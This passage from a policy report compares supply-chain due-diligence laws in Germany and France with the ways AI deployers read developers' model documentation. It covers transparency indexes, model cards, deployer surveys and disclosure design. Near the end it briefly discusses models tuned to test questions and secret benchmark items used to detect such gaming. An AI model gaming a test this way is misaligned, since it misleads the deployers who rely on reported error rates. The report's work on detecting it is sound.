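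In Germany, the government has weakened enforcement without waiting for parliament. A bill from September 2025 would end companies' annual reports and, according to WPK's *Immediate relief for companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act*, abolish nine of the thirteen offences. Later that month, the economics ministry told the regulator, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), to pursue only "serious" violations, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* found in August 2026 that parliament had still not voted on the bill. BAFA's supply-chain department had filled 83 of its 101 posts, and only 38 of those employees were working on supply-chain checks. Van Rinsum's *Reformpaket der Koalition* (2026) reports that the governing coalition agreed in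 July to adopt the EU's thresholds, which would leave about 150 German companies covered.

The German bill would create a duty to act with no duty to report. Companies would still have to document their work internally, and BAFA could ask for the documents, but unions and campaigners would lose an important source of information. A French case suggests that public reports can help claimants' lawyers enforce a duty to act, even if few investors read them. In 2026 a Paris court ordered the oil company TotalEnergies to revise its vigilance plan within six months to cover emissions from sources such as the fuel its customers burn. According to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), the court relied on the company's public disclosures. TotalEnergies has appealed.

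### Whether buyers dropped suppliers

In June 2020, the newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that, according to a leaked government paper, Germany's planned act would cover companies with at least 500 employees. Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains*, used the leak as a natural experiment. They used customs records from 2019 and 2020 to compare companies just above 500 employees, which now had reason to expect the duty, with companies just below. They counted an import as high-risk if its industry in its country of origin had a poor score for environmental, social and governance problems.

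Over the next six months, the value of the larger companies' imports of the average product from a high-risk source fell by up to 23% relative to the smaller companies, mostly because some companies stopped importing a product from a country. In the version published in 2026, Keilbach, Koetter and colleagues estimated that the effect was to lower the likelihood of buying a product from a high-risk country by 3.5 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among profitable companies that already had several sources for the product.

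This is good evidence that an upcoming duty makes some companies leave a country, but not that they read anything about their suppliers. A company could have dropped Bangladesh from a list without looking at a single factory. The customs records do not include the names of foreign suppliers, so the researchers could not see whether a company moved from a bad factory to a better one in the same country. The effect on the average company's total imports was not statistically significant. The final act applied first to companies with at least 3,000 employees and later to those with at least 1,000, so companies just above 500 never came under it.

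The French law seems to have had less effect on where companies buy. *How Due Diligence Shapes Firms' Imports* (Marchal, Abdelsalam and Steglich, 2026) found that covered companies exposed to human-rights risks were already buying less from high-risk countries before the law and continued to afterward. It concludes that the law did not measurably change sourcing. The working paper described in ESCP Business School's *Concerns over the EU Supply Chain Act appear overstated* compared 73 listed French companies with similar companies in eight other European countries and found that the number of suppliers stayed broadly stable.

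Company size may explain the difference. German companies with fewer than 1,000 employees imported an average of €375,000 of high-risk goods a year, compared with €22 million for larger companies. A factory owner might install fire doors to keep a large customer but would be unlikely to do so for a small one. The French law covers only very large companies, which can press their suppliers to change, whereas a small importer often finds it cheaper to leave a supplier.

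### Business surveys and import figures from interested parties

The German Economic Institute (IW), which employers' associations fund, has produced some of the most widely quoted figures on withdrawal. In its February 2022 survey, before the act took effect, about 12% of German companies said they intended to withdraw from suppliers in developing and emerging countries, as DW reported. Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan later reported for the same institute, in *Data-based results on the effects of the German supply chain act*, that clothing imports from countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan had fallen by more than 20% after the act began. This before-and-after figure does not isolate the act's effect, because European retailers had bought heavily in 2022 and were running down their stocks the following year. The customs study is more convincing because it compared two groups of companies that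 faced the same market.

Germanwatch and Misereor, which support the act, also have an interest in the findings of their report, *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz?* (2026). It draws on 21 interviews with people from unions, associations, companies and civil society. Singsit's *'Effective' German supply chain law under threat from new proposals* (2026) summarises the report's examples, which include truck drivers who pursued unpaid wages and Turkish unions that used the act to defend freedom of association. These cases show that the act can help people, but not how often it does. Table.Media's *Supply chain laws* (2025), a commentary on company surveys, observes that supporters and opponents both cite the surveys and that the data only partly support some of the conclusions.

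### Scores and inspections

Studies that use ratings of companies' social performance have reached different conclusions about the French law. Lafarre and Rombouts (2026), in *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs*, found that human-rights scores from the data provider LSEG improved after the law, especially at companies that started with low scores. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues used LSEG and S&P Global scores for 141 listed French companies from 2010 to 2023 to compare those covered by the law with those too small to be covered. Several social and environmental scores fell, particularly in areas where the law had increased the risk of a lawsuit.

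Both studies use scores based largely on what companies publish, and neither measured conditions in factories. LSEG also ranks each company within its industry, so a company's score can fall because its competitors improved. Lafarre and Rombouts think their result may reflect better procedures and disclosure more than a reduction in harm. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues suggest that covered companies may have stopped tailoring their reports to the raters' checklists, or that lawsuits exposed faults the raters had missed. A more honest report could lower a company's score while its conduct stayed the same or improved.

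BAFA, the German regulator, carried out 851 checks on its own initiative and rated compliance good to very good at the large majority of companies, according to a Bundestag paper that cites BAFA's 2024 report. It also received 290 complaints. Under the voluntary policy that preceded the act, official monitoring had found that only a small share of companies met the standard, according to a Bundestag research paper. The two assessments used different tests, so the size of the improvement is unclear, and a company with good procedures can still have bad suppliers. BAFA had not fined anyone by late August 2025, according to Mondaq's *German Government follows up on promise to change German Supply Chain Act*, and the act gives victims no right to damages.

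### Whether a duty makes buyers read

None of this research observed purchasing managers using suppliers' documents. The closest evidence is about staffing. Germanwatch and Misereor report that companies expecting a weaker German act cut posts and halted work in their supply chains. If that is right, the act had created jobs for people who examined suppliers, and those jobs depended on managers believing that somebody would enforce it. Importers in the customs study also responded to expectations, reacting to a newspaper report about a stricter law two and a half years before any law took effect.

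A buyer can also meet its duty by passing the work to its suppliers. It sends each one a questionnaire, adds a contract clause requiring the supplier to respect human rights, and files the replies. The German chambers of commerce complain in a briefing, DIHK's *LkSG*, that companies burden their business partners with information requests and pass their own obligations down the chain. The chambers represent those partners and oppose much of the act, but the complaint is plausible. A small supplier with 40 large customers may have to answer 40 versions of the same questions. A factory that depends on those customers is also unlikely to admit that it locks its fire exits.

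DIHK adds that the German bill would not relieve suppliers, because large companies would no longer have to report to the state but would still have to investigate. By contrast, one aim of the EU's 2026 amendments is to limit this "trickle-down effect", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). Companies are to start with information that is reasonably available and ask smaller partners only for what they cannot reasonably get elsewhere. That should reduce the paperwork, though it may also give a company an excuse not to ask.

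Shared audits are a better answer where many buyers use the same supplier, as the smelter programme showed. There is little evidence on whether the French and German laws led to more shared audits.

### Cost, withdrawal and bad audits

Two studies count against the claim that France's duty of vigilance law did serious damage to large French companies. Critics of due-diligence laws had predicted that such laws would make companies less competitive. *The French duty of vigilance law* (Reinsberg and Steinert, 2025) used data on 11,504 French companies. According to the University of Zurich's *Ethical Supply Chains*, the study compared companies just above and below the law's size threshold and found no evidence that the law reduced profit or revenue. The ESCP paper found that costs rose in the first year, but that the ratio of costs to sales fell by about 10% in the long run. That fall is hard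 to believe as an effect of the law alone, because a company whose costs fell from 90% to 81% of its sales would almost double its profit margin. Neither study covers costs that large companies passed to their suppliers.

Withdrawal from poor countries is a more serious objection, because the workers the law is meant to protect may lose their jobs. Supporters can reply that the German act treats ending a contract as a last resort and that large French companies did not measurably change where they bought, but this reply is weaker for smaller companies. The German importers left before any contract or regulator required them to do anything, and a last-resort rule could not have stopped them from placing their next order in another country. The EU's higher thresholds might reduce such withdrawals by exempting companies that have little influence over suppliers, though they also exempt many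 that could have done more.

Audits can be worthless. In 2012, an inspection firm certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under a leading labour standard, and a few weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people. A law that accepted any certificate as proof of diligence would encourage more audits of this kind. Fixed minimums have a similar weakness. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues cite research on India, where a law required companies to spend 2% of profits on social causes and those that had been spending more cut back towards 2%. They argue that the French standard avoids this because it is open-ended, so nobody can be sure in advance what is enough. The Yves Rocher judgment supports them, since the court considered the risk the company had missed and not just its code of conduct. The drawback is that even a careful company can't be sure it has done enough.

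### What a duty changes for an AI deployer

The pharmacy chain had no reason to act on a good test of its model when customers bore nine-tenths of the harm from wrong doses. If the chain bears a share *s* of the 300 in harm, it will act on a flag from the test once its expected loss from launching, 0.18 × 300 × *s*, exceeds its expected gain, 0.08 × 100 = 8. That happens when *s* is above about 15%. In this example, a law that made the chain pay the full 300 in one case out of six would be enough, but an unenforced law would not change its decision.

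A heavier duty can make information worth more. Suppose damages and fines bring the chain's loss from an unsafe launch to 600. Launching without a test result would then be worth 80 − 120 = −40, so the chain would keep using the telephone. If it had the test result and launched only after a pass, it could expect 72 − 12 = 60. The result is worth 60 to the chain, compared with 46 when the loss was 300. But if the developer won't supply the result, the chain gives up an assistant that was probably safe, much as the German importers gave up suppliers they knew little about.

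A duty on deployers therefore works best alongside a right to information from developers. In supply chains, large buyers send questionnaires to small suppliers that cannot refuse. But a pharmacy chain would send its questions to one of the largest technology companies in the world, which could ignore them. The pharmacy chain is more like the small importer, whose only effective response was to leave.

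Some deployers already have a legal duty to check their suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial companies to assess a technology supplier before signing a contract. If the service supports an important function, the contract must also let the company and its supervisor inspect the supplier. Makers of medical devices sold in the United States must evaluate their suppliers in proportion to the risk and, where applicable, get a written agreement that the supplier will warn them before making a change that affects the agreed requirements. A developer that sold a model for use in such a device might have to promise earlier notice than Colorado's act requires.

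White House memoranda of April 2025 also required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, and write contracts that secure the information they need from vendors. Agencies answer mainly to the White House for this, so the pressure to comply depends on who is in office. In the EU, deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions once the AI Act's postponed rules apply. The EU's revised product-liability rules will also cover ordinary software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a company that supplies a defective AI assistant may owe damages to a person the assistant injures, even if the company was not careless.

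A duty placed on American hospitals, as buyers, improved the information they get from suppliers. A health-privacy rule under HIPAA made hospitals assess the risks to electronic patient data, including data on scanners and infusion pumps whose software they could not examine. Hospitals needed answers from the manufacturers, and in 2004 industry and professional bodies published a common form for manufacturers to fill in, the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security. It contains specific questions, such as whether a device can encrypt the data it stores and whether it records who has used it. The HIPAA rule did not require manufacturers to complete the form, but hospitals made it a routine part of buying equipment. If a manufacturer answers "no" to a question, the hospital's security staff know they have to protect the device in some other way.

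The form covers security because the hospitals had a duty to protect it. A pharmacy chain subject to HIPAA has a similar reason to ask where a developer stores customers' messages, but HIPAA gives it no reason to ask how often the model misstates a child's dose.

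## What AI documentation contains and how deployers use it

The pharmacy chain is also unlikely to find that error rate in a developer's published documents, because developers publish much more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 large developers and found that 12 had published evaluations of their main model's capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested the model's risks before release and published the results with the model.

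### What the transparency index found

The index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses publicly. Thirty-four concern inputs such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use the model and how the company handles the effects. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could respond before the scores became final.

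The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford CRFM's official project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists the December 2025 paper as the latest edition.

Scores have fallen since 2024, but the two sets of scores are not directly comparable because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in broad terms such as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also added four companies, two of which received the lowest scores.

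Still, some companies became less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but not those of its 2025 model. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all faced the same new indicators and prepared their own reports, but Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Google's fell by six and Amazon's by two.

The table shows the average score in ten of the index's areas.

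| Area | Average score | Example of what earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream mitigations | 75% | Recommending protections to companies that build on the model |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | Listing prohibited uses |
| Release | 69% | Publishing terms of use and a log of changes |
| Model behaviour policy | 67% | Stating what the model should refuse to do |
| Capabilities | 40% | Publishing test results on what the model can do |
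| Model mitigations | 37% | Showing how well the safeguards work |
| Risks | 32% | Publishing test results on possible harms |
| Impact | 29% | Naming the main products that use the model |
| Usage data | 25% | Reporting how much people use the model |
| Data properties | 15% | Stating the size and languages of the training data |

Developers scored best on disclosing rules and advice and worst on disclosing measurements, much as British companies wrote more about their anti-slavery policies than about whether those policies worked. All 13 developers published their terms of use, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published an evaluation of how well their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues point out that terms of use can help a developer defend itself in court, whereas disclosing risks may invite lawsuits.

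The high score for downstream mitigations is good news for deployers, because much of that area is advice written for them. The pharmacy chain could follow the advice on resisting manipulation without knowing how often manipulation succeeds, but it would not know how much protection the advice gave.

Even the published capability scores are hard to interpret, because no company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Suppose a model saw 30% of the questions in a medicines test during training and answers all of those correctly, but gets 90% of the others right. Its score will be 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 90% = 93%. The developer would report an error rate of 7%, but customers asking new questions would see an error rate of 10%.

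Business customers may get better documentation. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want assurances because they take on some of the model's risks. This pattern would support the assumption behind the AI laws, but it rests on only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored slightly below the overall average. All four also prepared their own reports, which tends to raise scores. Their lead was greatest on inputs such as training data, from which the pharmacy chain would learn little about doses.

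The index cannot yet show whether the law has improved documentation. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not, but the code came out midway through the project, so the researchers doubt that it affected the scores. The index also covers only what companies publish, whereas EU law lets them share their documentation only with downstream providers.

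*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of models for public-sector use, comes closer to the EU's requirements. It scored 39 models on 21 questions about documentation under the AI Act, and they averaged 26.9 points out of 42, or 64%. Apertus 70B, which a Swiss project designed with the act in mind, scored highest, with 38 points. This suggests that a developer can satisfy most of such a checklist if it plans to from the start. But the act's list of what developers must tell downstream providers does not include test results, so a high score does not show that a model is safe.

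### A vague passage and a precise one

Google's description of how it releases models shows what such scores can miss. Wan and colleagues cite it as an example of disclosing release stages, one of the index's indicators. It begins, "As appropriate, we use a multi-layered approach to model deployment". Release "may start with testing internally", then extend to trusted outside testers and later to a small share of users. Google also says it has "careful protocols and additional testing and mitigations" before it offers a product to people under 18.

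The passage gives a specific order of stages and a specific example, letting Gemini Ultra users try a model first. But "as appropriate" and "may" leave Google free to skip a stage, and the promise of careful protocols is stock wording. The sentence about under-18s concerns children who use the product, whereas the pharmacy chain is worried about parents who ask on a child's behalf. The chain would also need to know what the testers looked for, how often the model failed, and what result would have stopped the release. The passage doesn't include this information, though Google may publish some of it elsewhere.

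IBM was far more precise about cost, estimating that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final run of the main training stage. That disclosure is too specific for another developer to copy into its own model card. But it would be as useless to the pharmacy chain as Google's careful protocols, because no figure for data processing would change the decision to launch.

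Both passages raise a score that counts disclosures. That makes sense for an index that also serves researchers, journalists and policymakers, some of whom have good reason to ask what a model cost. But a deployer could be misled if it took a company's total score as a measure of how well it could judge that company's model.

### What developers report about harm

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded the detail of what developers reported. The study drew on 186 reports that developers published with new models and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It covered seven topics, including bias, privacy, offensive or harmful content, and whether a model works worse for some groups than for others. On each topic, a report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the model can show bias, 2 for a concrete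 result, and 3 for a concrete result with enough detail for readers to interpret it.

Developers averaged 0.72 per topic, less than the score for a vague mention. Among the 16 developers shown in the paper, Meta had the highest average, 1.18, due in good part to its reporting on environmental costs.

Outside researchers averaged 2.62, but this comparison probably favors them. Developers' reports got a zero for every topic they left out, while outside researchers generally write about topics they have tested. The search for outside research also included only peer-reviewed papers.

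Some developers used to report more. Meta scored 3 for its reporting on bias in OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only 0 or 1 for each later Llama release in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. One employee of a commercial developer told them that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that the company downplayed it. Another said that companies leave out environmental effects because they don't want to look bad.

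Developers wrote most consistently about offensive and harmful content. Interviewees explained that such content is easier to measure than most other topics and that corporate customers fear being embarrassed by it. This fits the idea that developers respond to what buyers care about. So does one interviewee's remark that developers often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The interviews were too few to show how common this attitude is.

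A company could get full marks on all seven topics without disclosing its model's error rate on doses. A section on whether the model works worse for some groups might help the chain if it covered, say, customers who write poor English, but companies averaged only 0.68 on that topic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that developers of the leading models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks.

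Developers also publish little about harm that occurs after release. In its 2026 review, Partnership on AI rated 13 organisations on four practices, using more than 150 papers, websites and reports. It found that the leaders had made significant progress in sharing information on how people use models. The leaders had made moderate progress in sharing information on incidents and breaches of usage policies, and the others had made only limited progress. The review also found that developers prioritise feedback on security risks over other safety concerns. A pharmacist who wanted to report that a model gave a wrong dose might therefore find a reporting channel designed mainly for people who find ways to hack the model.

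### Model cards for downloadable models

Many deployers use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Most developers share them on Hugging Face, a website where each model's page displays its card, if it has one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models there had a card. The median card was about 238 words long, and lengths ranged from 11 characters to about 2.8 million words.

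*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, 75.2% had fields specifically about safety and 85% stated a licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

Chae and colleagues searched the 500 cards for keywords to see which risks they mentioned. Of these, 288 mentioned information security, 256 mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, and 183 mentioned harmful bias. A keyword search cannot distinguish a test result from a disclaimer. Chae and colleagues report that safety sections often rely on stock warnings such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the model was tested or when it fails.

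The cards also tend to leave out where a model's behaviour came from. Developers often train a new model partly on the output of an older one, and the new model can pick up the older one's patterns of refusing or complying. If the pharmacy chain knew that two models had been trained on the same source, it might suspect that both had the same outdated dose. Without that information, it might take their agreement as confirmation that the dose was correct.

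The amount of safety information in a card depends mostly on who wrote it. Chae and colleagues found that cards from the same developer resembled one another, and that Meta and Google used more safety terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. The *MÖVE* scores suggest the same, because OpenAI's two open-weight models in the top ten had the same score as each other, as did Meta's two and Google's three.

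Chae and colleagues had a reason to look for gaps, because their position paper argues for a new safety template. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found broadly similar results in a smaller check of popular models, where 12 of 18 cards had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The card for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, has separate sections on misuse, limitations and bias, so developers can cover these subjects in a card if they want to.

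### When the model changes after the card

A card that was accurate at release may later describe a version the customer no longer uses. All 13 companies in the transparency index published a change log, but six of them, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, published no rules for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues warn that customers of such companies may struggle to ensure they are using the right version.

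*Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on what they disclose about their models after release. The average score was 44.4% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points (62.2%), and Meta scored lowest, with eight.

The study also scored seven hosting companies, which run other developers' models for paying customers. Six met three of the four criteria. The main gaps concerned changes to the underlying model and quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it is cheaper to run. Quantization can alter some of a model's answers. A pharmacy chain could therefore read an accurate card, rent a model of the same name from a host, and get a version that makes more mistakes than the one the developer tested.

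### Whether the builders of AI products read the documents

The most detailed evidence on how deployers use documentation comes from developers who build software on models that others have trained. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed hour-long interviews with 16 of these developers and then surveyed 86 others. They asked interviewees about their safety concerns and what they did about them when choosing, building with and running a model.

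Only five of the 16 mentioned studying information about the model, such as research papers or benchmark results on its ethics and robustness. Three mentioned looking at what was in the training data. Eight relied on the model's supplier to follow good safety practice, while 14 tested the model themselves, though some just tried a few random questions. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers do too little about safety when they select a model, which is when documentation could most easily change their choice.

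Five out of 16 is probably an underestimate of how many interviewees read documentation. The interviewers asked open questions, so someone who routinely skims model cards might not have thought to mention it as a safety practice. To keep the survey short, the researchers asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded studying model information. The study therefore doesn't measure how often people consult documentation.

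The survey is more informative about how good respondents think the documentation is. 84% agreed that poor documentation made safety work harder, and it tied with a lack of staff as the most serious of 11 challenges, at 4.26 on a five-point scale. One interviewee complained that the available benchmarks often did not match their project's task and field, and the pharmacy chain would have the same complaint. Better documents would not help everyone, since 86% of respondents agreed that gaps in technical knowledge were also a challenge.

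Only 12.5% of the interviewees and 9.3% of those surveyed described a system whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage, so people building a medicines assistant might read documentation more carefully. But one interviewee used disclaimers in the company's own documentation to avoid responsibility for safety failures. Stock wording can therefore enter both when the developer writes the model's card and when the software firm writes instructions for the pharmacy.

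*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 400 people, conducted between October 2025 and April 2026. The respondents included 94 builders, who were either AI developers or product staff adding AI to their companies' products. Of the builders, 76% knew of model cards, compared with 32% of ordinary users. Builders who knew of system cards rated the cards' usefulness at 80 out of 100.

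Builders seemed fairly satisfied, and 53% said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well. This need not contradict the complaints in the earlier survey, because the two groups answered different questions. Smith and colleagues asked about transparency in general, including privacy notices and whether a chatbot cites its sources, while Gao and colleagues asked about obstacles to safety work. A programmer may find all the information needed to connect a model without learning how often it fails.

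Smith and colleagues also gave builders two imaginary situations and asked them to pick the three kinds of information they would find most useful in each. In the first, they were asking a chatbot an everyday question, and 15% chose information on the limits of what the system should be used for. In the second, they were choosing a model for a product, and 38% did. The share who picked at least one item about how a developer governs its model, such as audits, benchmarks or public documentation, was 56% in the first situation and 77% in the second.

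The results suggest that builders want different information when they act as buyers. But the two situations differed in both the task and the stakes, so either could explain the change. People may also ask for information in a survey but not open the document when a deadline is near.

In the public sector, an AI product may also never reach the staff who would check its documents. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that cities often acquired AI outside the usual purchasing process. Even a city that has written good questions for its suppliers may not ask them when a supplier offers a free trial. Purchasing staff at British universities had the same difficulty with academics who bought things on their own.

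None of these studies observed a company choosing a model, so they cannot show whether legally required disclosure changed the choice. They also don't report how many companies have requested documents under Article 53 of the AI Act. Gao and colleagues finished their study before Article 53 began to apply in August 2025. Smith and colleagues surveyed builders after that date, but asked about their awareness and preferences, not their requests to suppliers. To measure an effect, researchers would need to know which models a company was considering, what it planned to do before it saw the documents, and what it did afterward. Procurement records might contain some of this, but companies rarely publish them.

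### Why downloads are a poor substitute

In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. They then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or only a sparse one, and weekly downloads of those models tended to rise afterward.

The experiment is some evidence that people notice documentation, or at least are more willing to try a model when they can see what it does. But it predates the AI laws, and a download does not mean that anyone deployed the model. Students and researchers download models out of curiosity, and automated software may fetch the same model many times.

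Downloads also cannot show whether a card led to a safer choice. In an invented example, 40 companies a week download a model, 10 of them for medical products. A new card reports that the model often gets doses wrong. The 10 medical companies choose other models, but the card's clear instructions attract 20 companies that want to sort emails, so downloads rise to 50. If the card had given the same instructions without the warning, kept the 10 medical companies and attracted 10 others, downloads would also have risen to 50, but the 10 risky deployments would have gone ahead.

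Later work gives little reason to think that models with more safety information in their documentation are more popular. Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety and governance terms in its card. This is weak evidence about readers, because all 500 models were already very popular. *Learning From the Best* found that the documentation features most closely linked to popularity helped people understand what a model is, try it, find related work and cite it. But the study did not measure safety content separately, so it could not have detected any link between it and popularity.

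### Three kinds of deployer

A deployer's access to information depends heavily on its bargaining position. A national pharmacy chain that expects to spend millions can ask for the results of a dose test, promise to keep them secret, and require notice before an update. Public audits do not cover what such customers receive. One company that declined to take part in the transparency index said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for businesses focused on corporate customers. Outsiders can't check how much that company tells its customers. The secrecy also prevents a small pharmacy from benefiting from what the national chain has learned.

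A small firm that signs up online gets the public documents and accepts the terms of use. The terms contain significant information about how liability is divided between the developer, the deployer and users, but the firm has little chance of changing them. It probably has no one who can repeat the developer's tests, so it may have no better option than to rely on the developer's reputation, as half of Gao and colleagues' interviewees did. In the EU, it could send the developer a question under the code of practice if the developer has signed the code and the firm knows what to ask.

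A company that downloads an open-weight model may have no supplier. Under EU law, the developer of a free and open-source model usually doesn't have to give it documentation, so the public model card and licence may be all it gets. These can be incomplete. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, and most come with a standard licence that lets people use them for any purpose. Alibaba also has a usage policy for them, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it.

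The pharmacy has one advantage over the other deployers, because the model on its own computers stays the same until someone there changes it. It can test the model on its own medicines questions and rely on the results as long as it keeps the same version, settings and instructions. It loses much of that advantage if it rents the model from a hosting company, because the host might quantize the model after the test, and the pharmacy would have to notice the change and test again.

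## Design features that would make AI disclosure useful for safety decisions

A pharmacy that rents its model would need to retest less if someone were required to give it reliable results for each version. American hospitals have received comparable information by law since January 2025. To get federal certification, makers of electronic health records must show users 31 facts about any predictive tool in their software, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, its known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performs.

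The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, decided in October to remove it. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these model cards while treating patients and that compliance costs discouraged investment. A large majority of public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety staff. The American Hospital Association also disagreed with ONC, according to TechTarget, so at least some buyers wanted the information.

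The cards' costs and effects are hard to determine. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives ONC's estimate of the savings, but that figure covers the whole rule, which also drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. ONC justified removing the cards partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit, according to *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Evidence of benefit is also limited for AI documentation generally. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats and found that only eight came with empirical evidence about their use. Many of the others came only with a completed example. The case for most of the features below therefore rests on evidence from other industries or on reasoning.

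### Results for each type of use

A developer can report an accurate average that still misleads a customer about its own use. In the earlier example, the developer correctly reported an error rate of 1.9%, but a pharmacy chain with many questions about children had a rate of 5.5%. A more useful disclosure would give separate results for common uses, such as answering medicines questions or ranking job applicants, and would split them by group where the risk differs between them. It would also list the model version, interface, standing instructions and filters used in the test.

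A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest that customers would benefit from receiving a "component" safety case for the model as well as results. Customers could then build it into the safety case for their own product. The researchers start from a safety case by Google DeepMind and apply the idea to an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its machines. They note that developers of the leading models do not currently supply component safety cases to customers.

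Testing costs rise quickly with the number of combinations. Covering ten uses, three settings and four versions a year would take 120 rounds of tests. Running the questions is cheap for a developer, but pharmacists have to write them and check the answers. Developers can also fairly object that they cannot foresee every use and that their results will not match those of the finished assistant. The pharmacy chain would still have to test its own product, but it could use the developer's results to reject a poor model before paying anyone to build on it.

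### What the developer did not test

When a developer doesn't report a test result, its customers can't interpret the omission unless they know whether it ran the test. A law could fix this by requiring the developer to say, for each use on a standard list, whether it tested the model for that use and, if it did, to give the result or a reason for withholding it. The security form that American hospitals get from device makers works in a similar way.

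Schwartz proposed a related rule for conflict minerals that he calls "disclose or explain". Companies would have to name their smelters and say whether each had passed an audit. They could explain why they used any that had not, and readers could judge whether the explanation was reasonable. He also wanted companies to publish the share of suppliers that answered their surveys, so readers could see how much each company did not know.

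Listing the tests that a developer has not run takes almost no effort. "Not tested" could therefore become the new stock wording, because a developer may prefer admitting ignorance to reporting a bad result. Buyers could discourage this by treating untested models as risky, but they would have no tested alternative if every developer skipped the same test. For the most dangerous uses, a law would have to require developers to run the test as well as disclose whether they ran it.

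American lawmakers would also have to consider the First Amendment. Maciá notes that it bars the government from compelling companies to make a statement that does not reduce the harm "to a material degree". A statement like "We did not test this model on children's doses" is probably easier to defend than the one about conflict-free products that a court struck down, because it is a plain fact about the developer's own work. The government might still need evidence that the statement helps someone.

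### A common test method

If two developers each report a 2% error rate on their own questions, a pharmacy chain choosing between their models still cannot tell which is safer, because one set of questions may be much harder. A common test would make the error rates comparable by giving both models the same questions, settings and marking scheme.

Some shared tests already exist. In December 2024 the industry consortium MLCommons released AILuminate, which grades models on twelve kinds of hazard. It mostly checks whether a model gives answers it should not, so a good grade is little evidence that a dose the model gives is correct. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test that other developers can also run. It consists of 5,000 health conversations with marking schemes written by doctors.

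A developer can train its model on any test it has seen, so AILuminate keeps some of its questions secret. If a model got 98% of the public questions right but only 91% of equally hard secret ones, the gap would suggest that the developer had tuned the model to the test, intentionally or not. But secret questions do not stay secret for long if a tester sends them through the developer's own servers. Writing new ones is therefore the main running cost.

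Companies that use the same methods also need to report them in the same way. Nearly all the companies in Schwartz's study sent suppliers the same survey, but some listed a given step under their first inquiry while others listed it under due diligence. He found the filings "difficult to compare and tedious to read".

Winecoff and Bogen describe a tension between standard and tailored documentation, which also applies to tests. A test that suits every customer may leave out the questions that matter most to a pharmacy. The best compromise is probably to use a common set of questions about medicines to choose between models, then the pharmacy chain's own questions to test the finished assistant.

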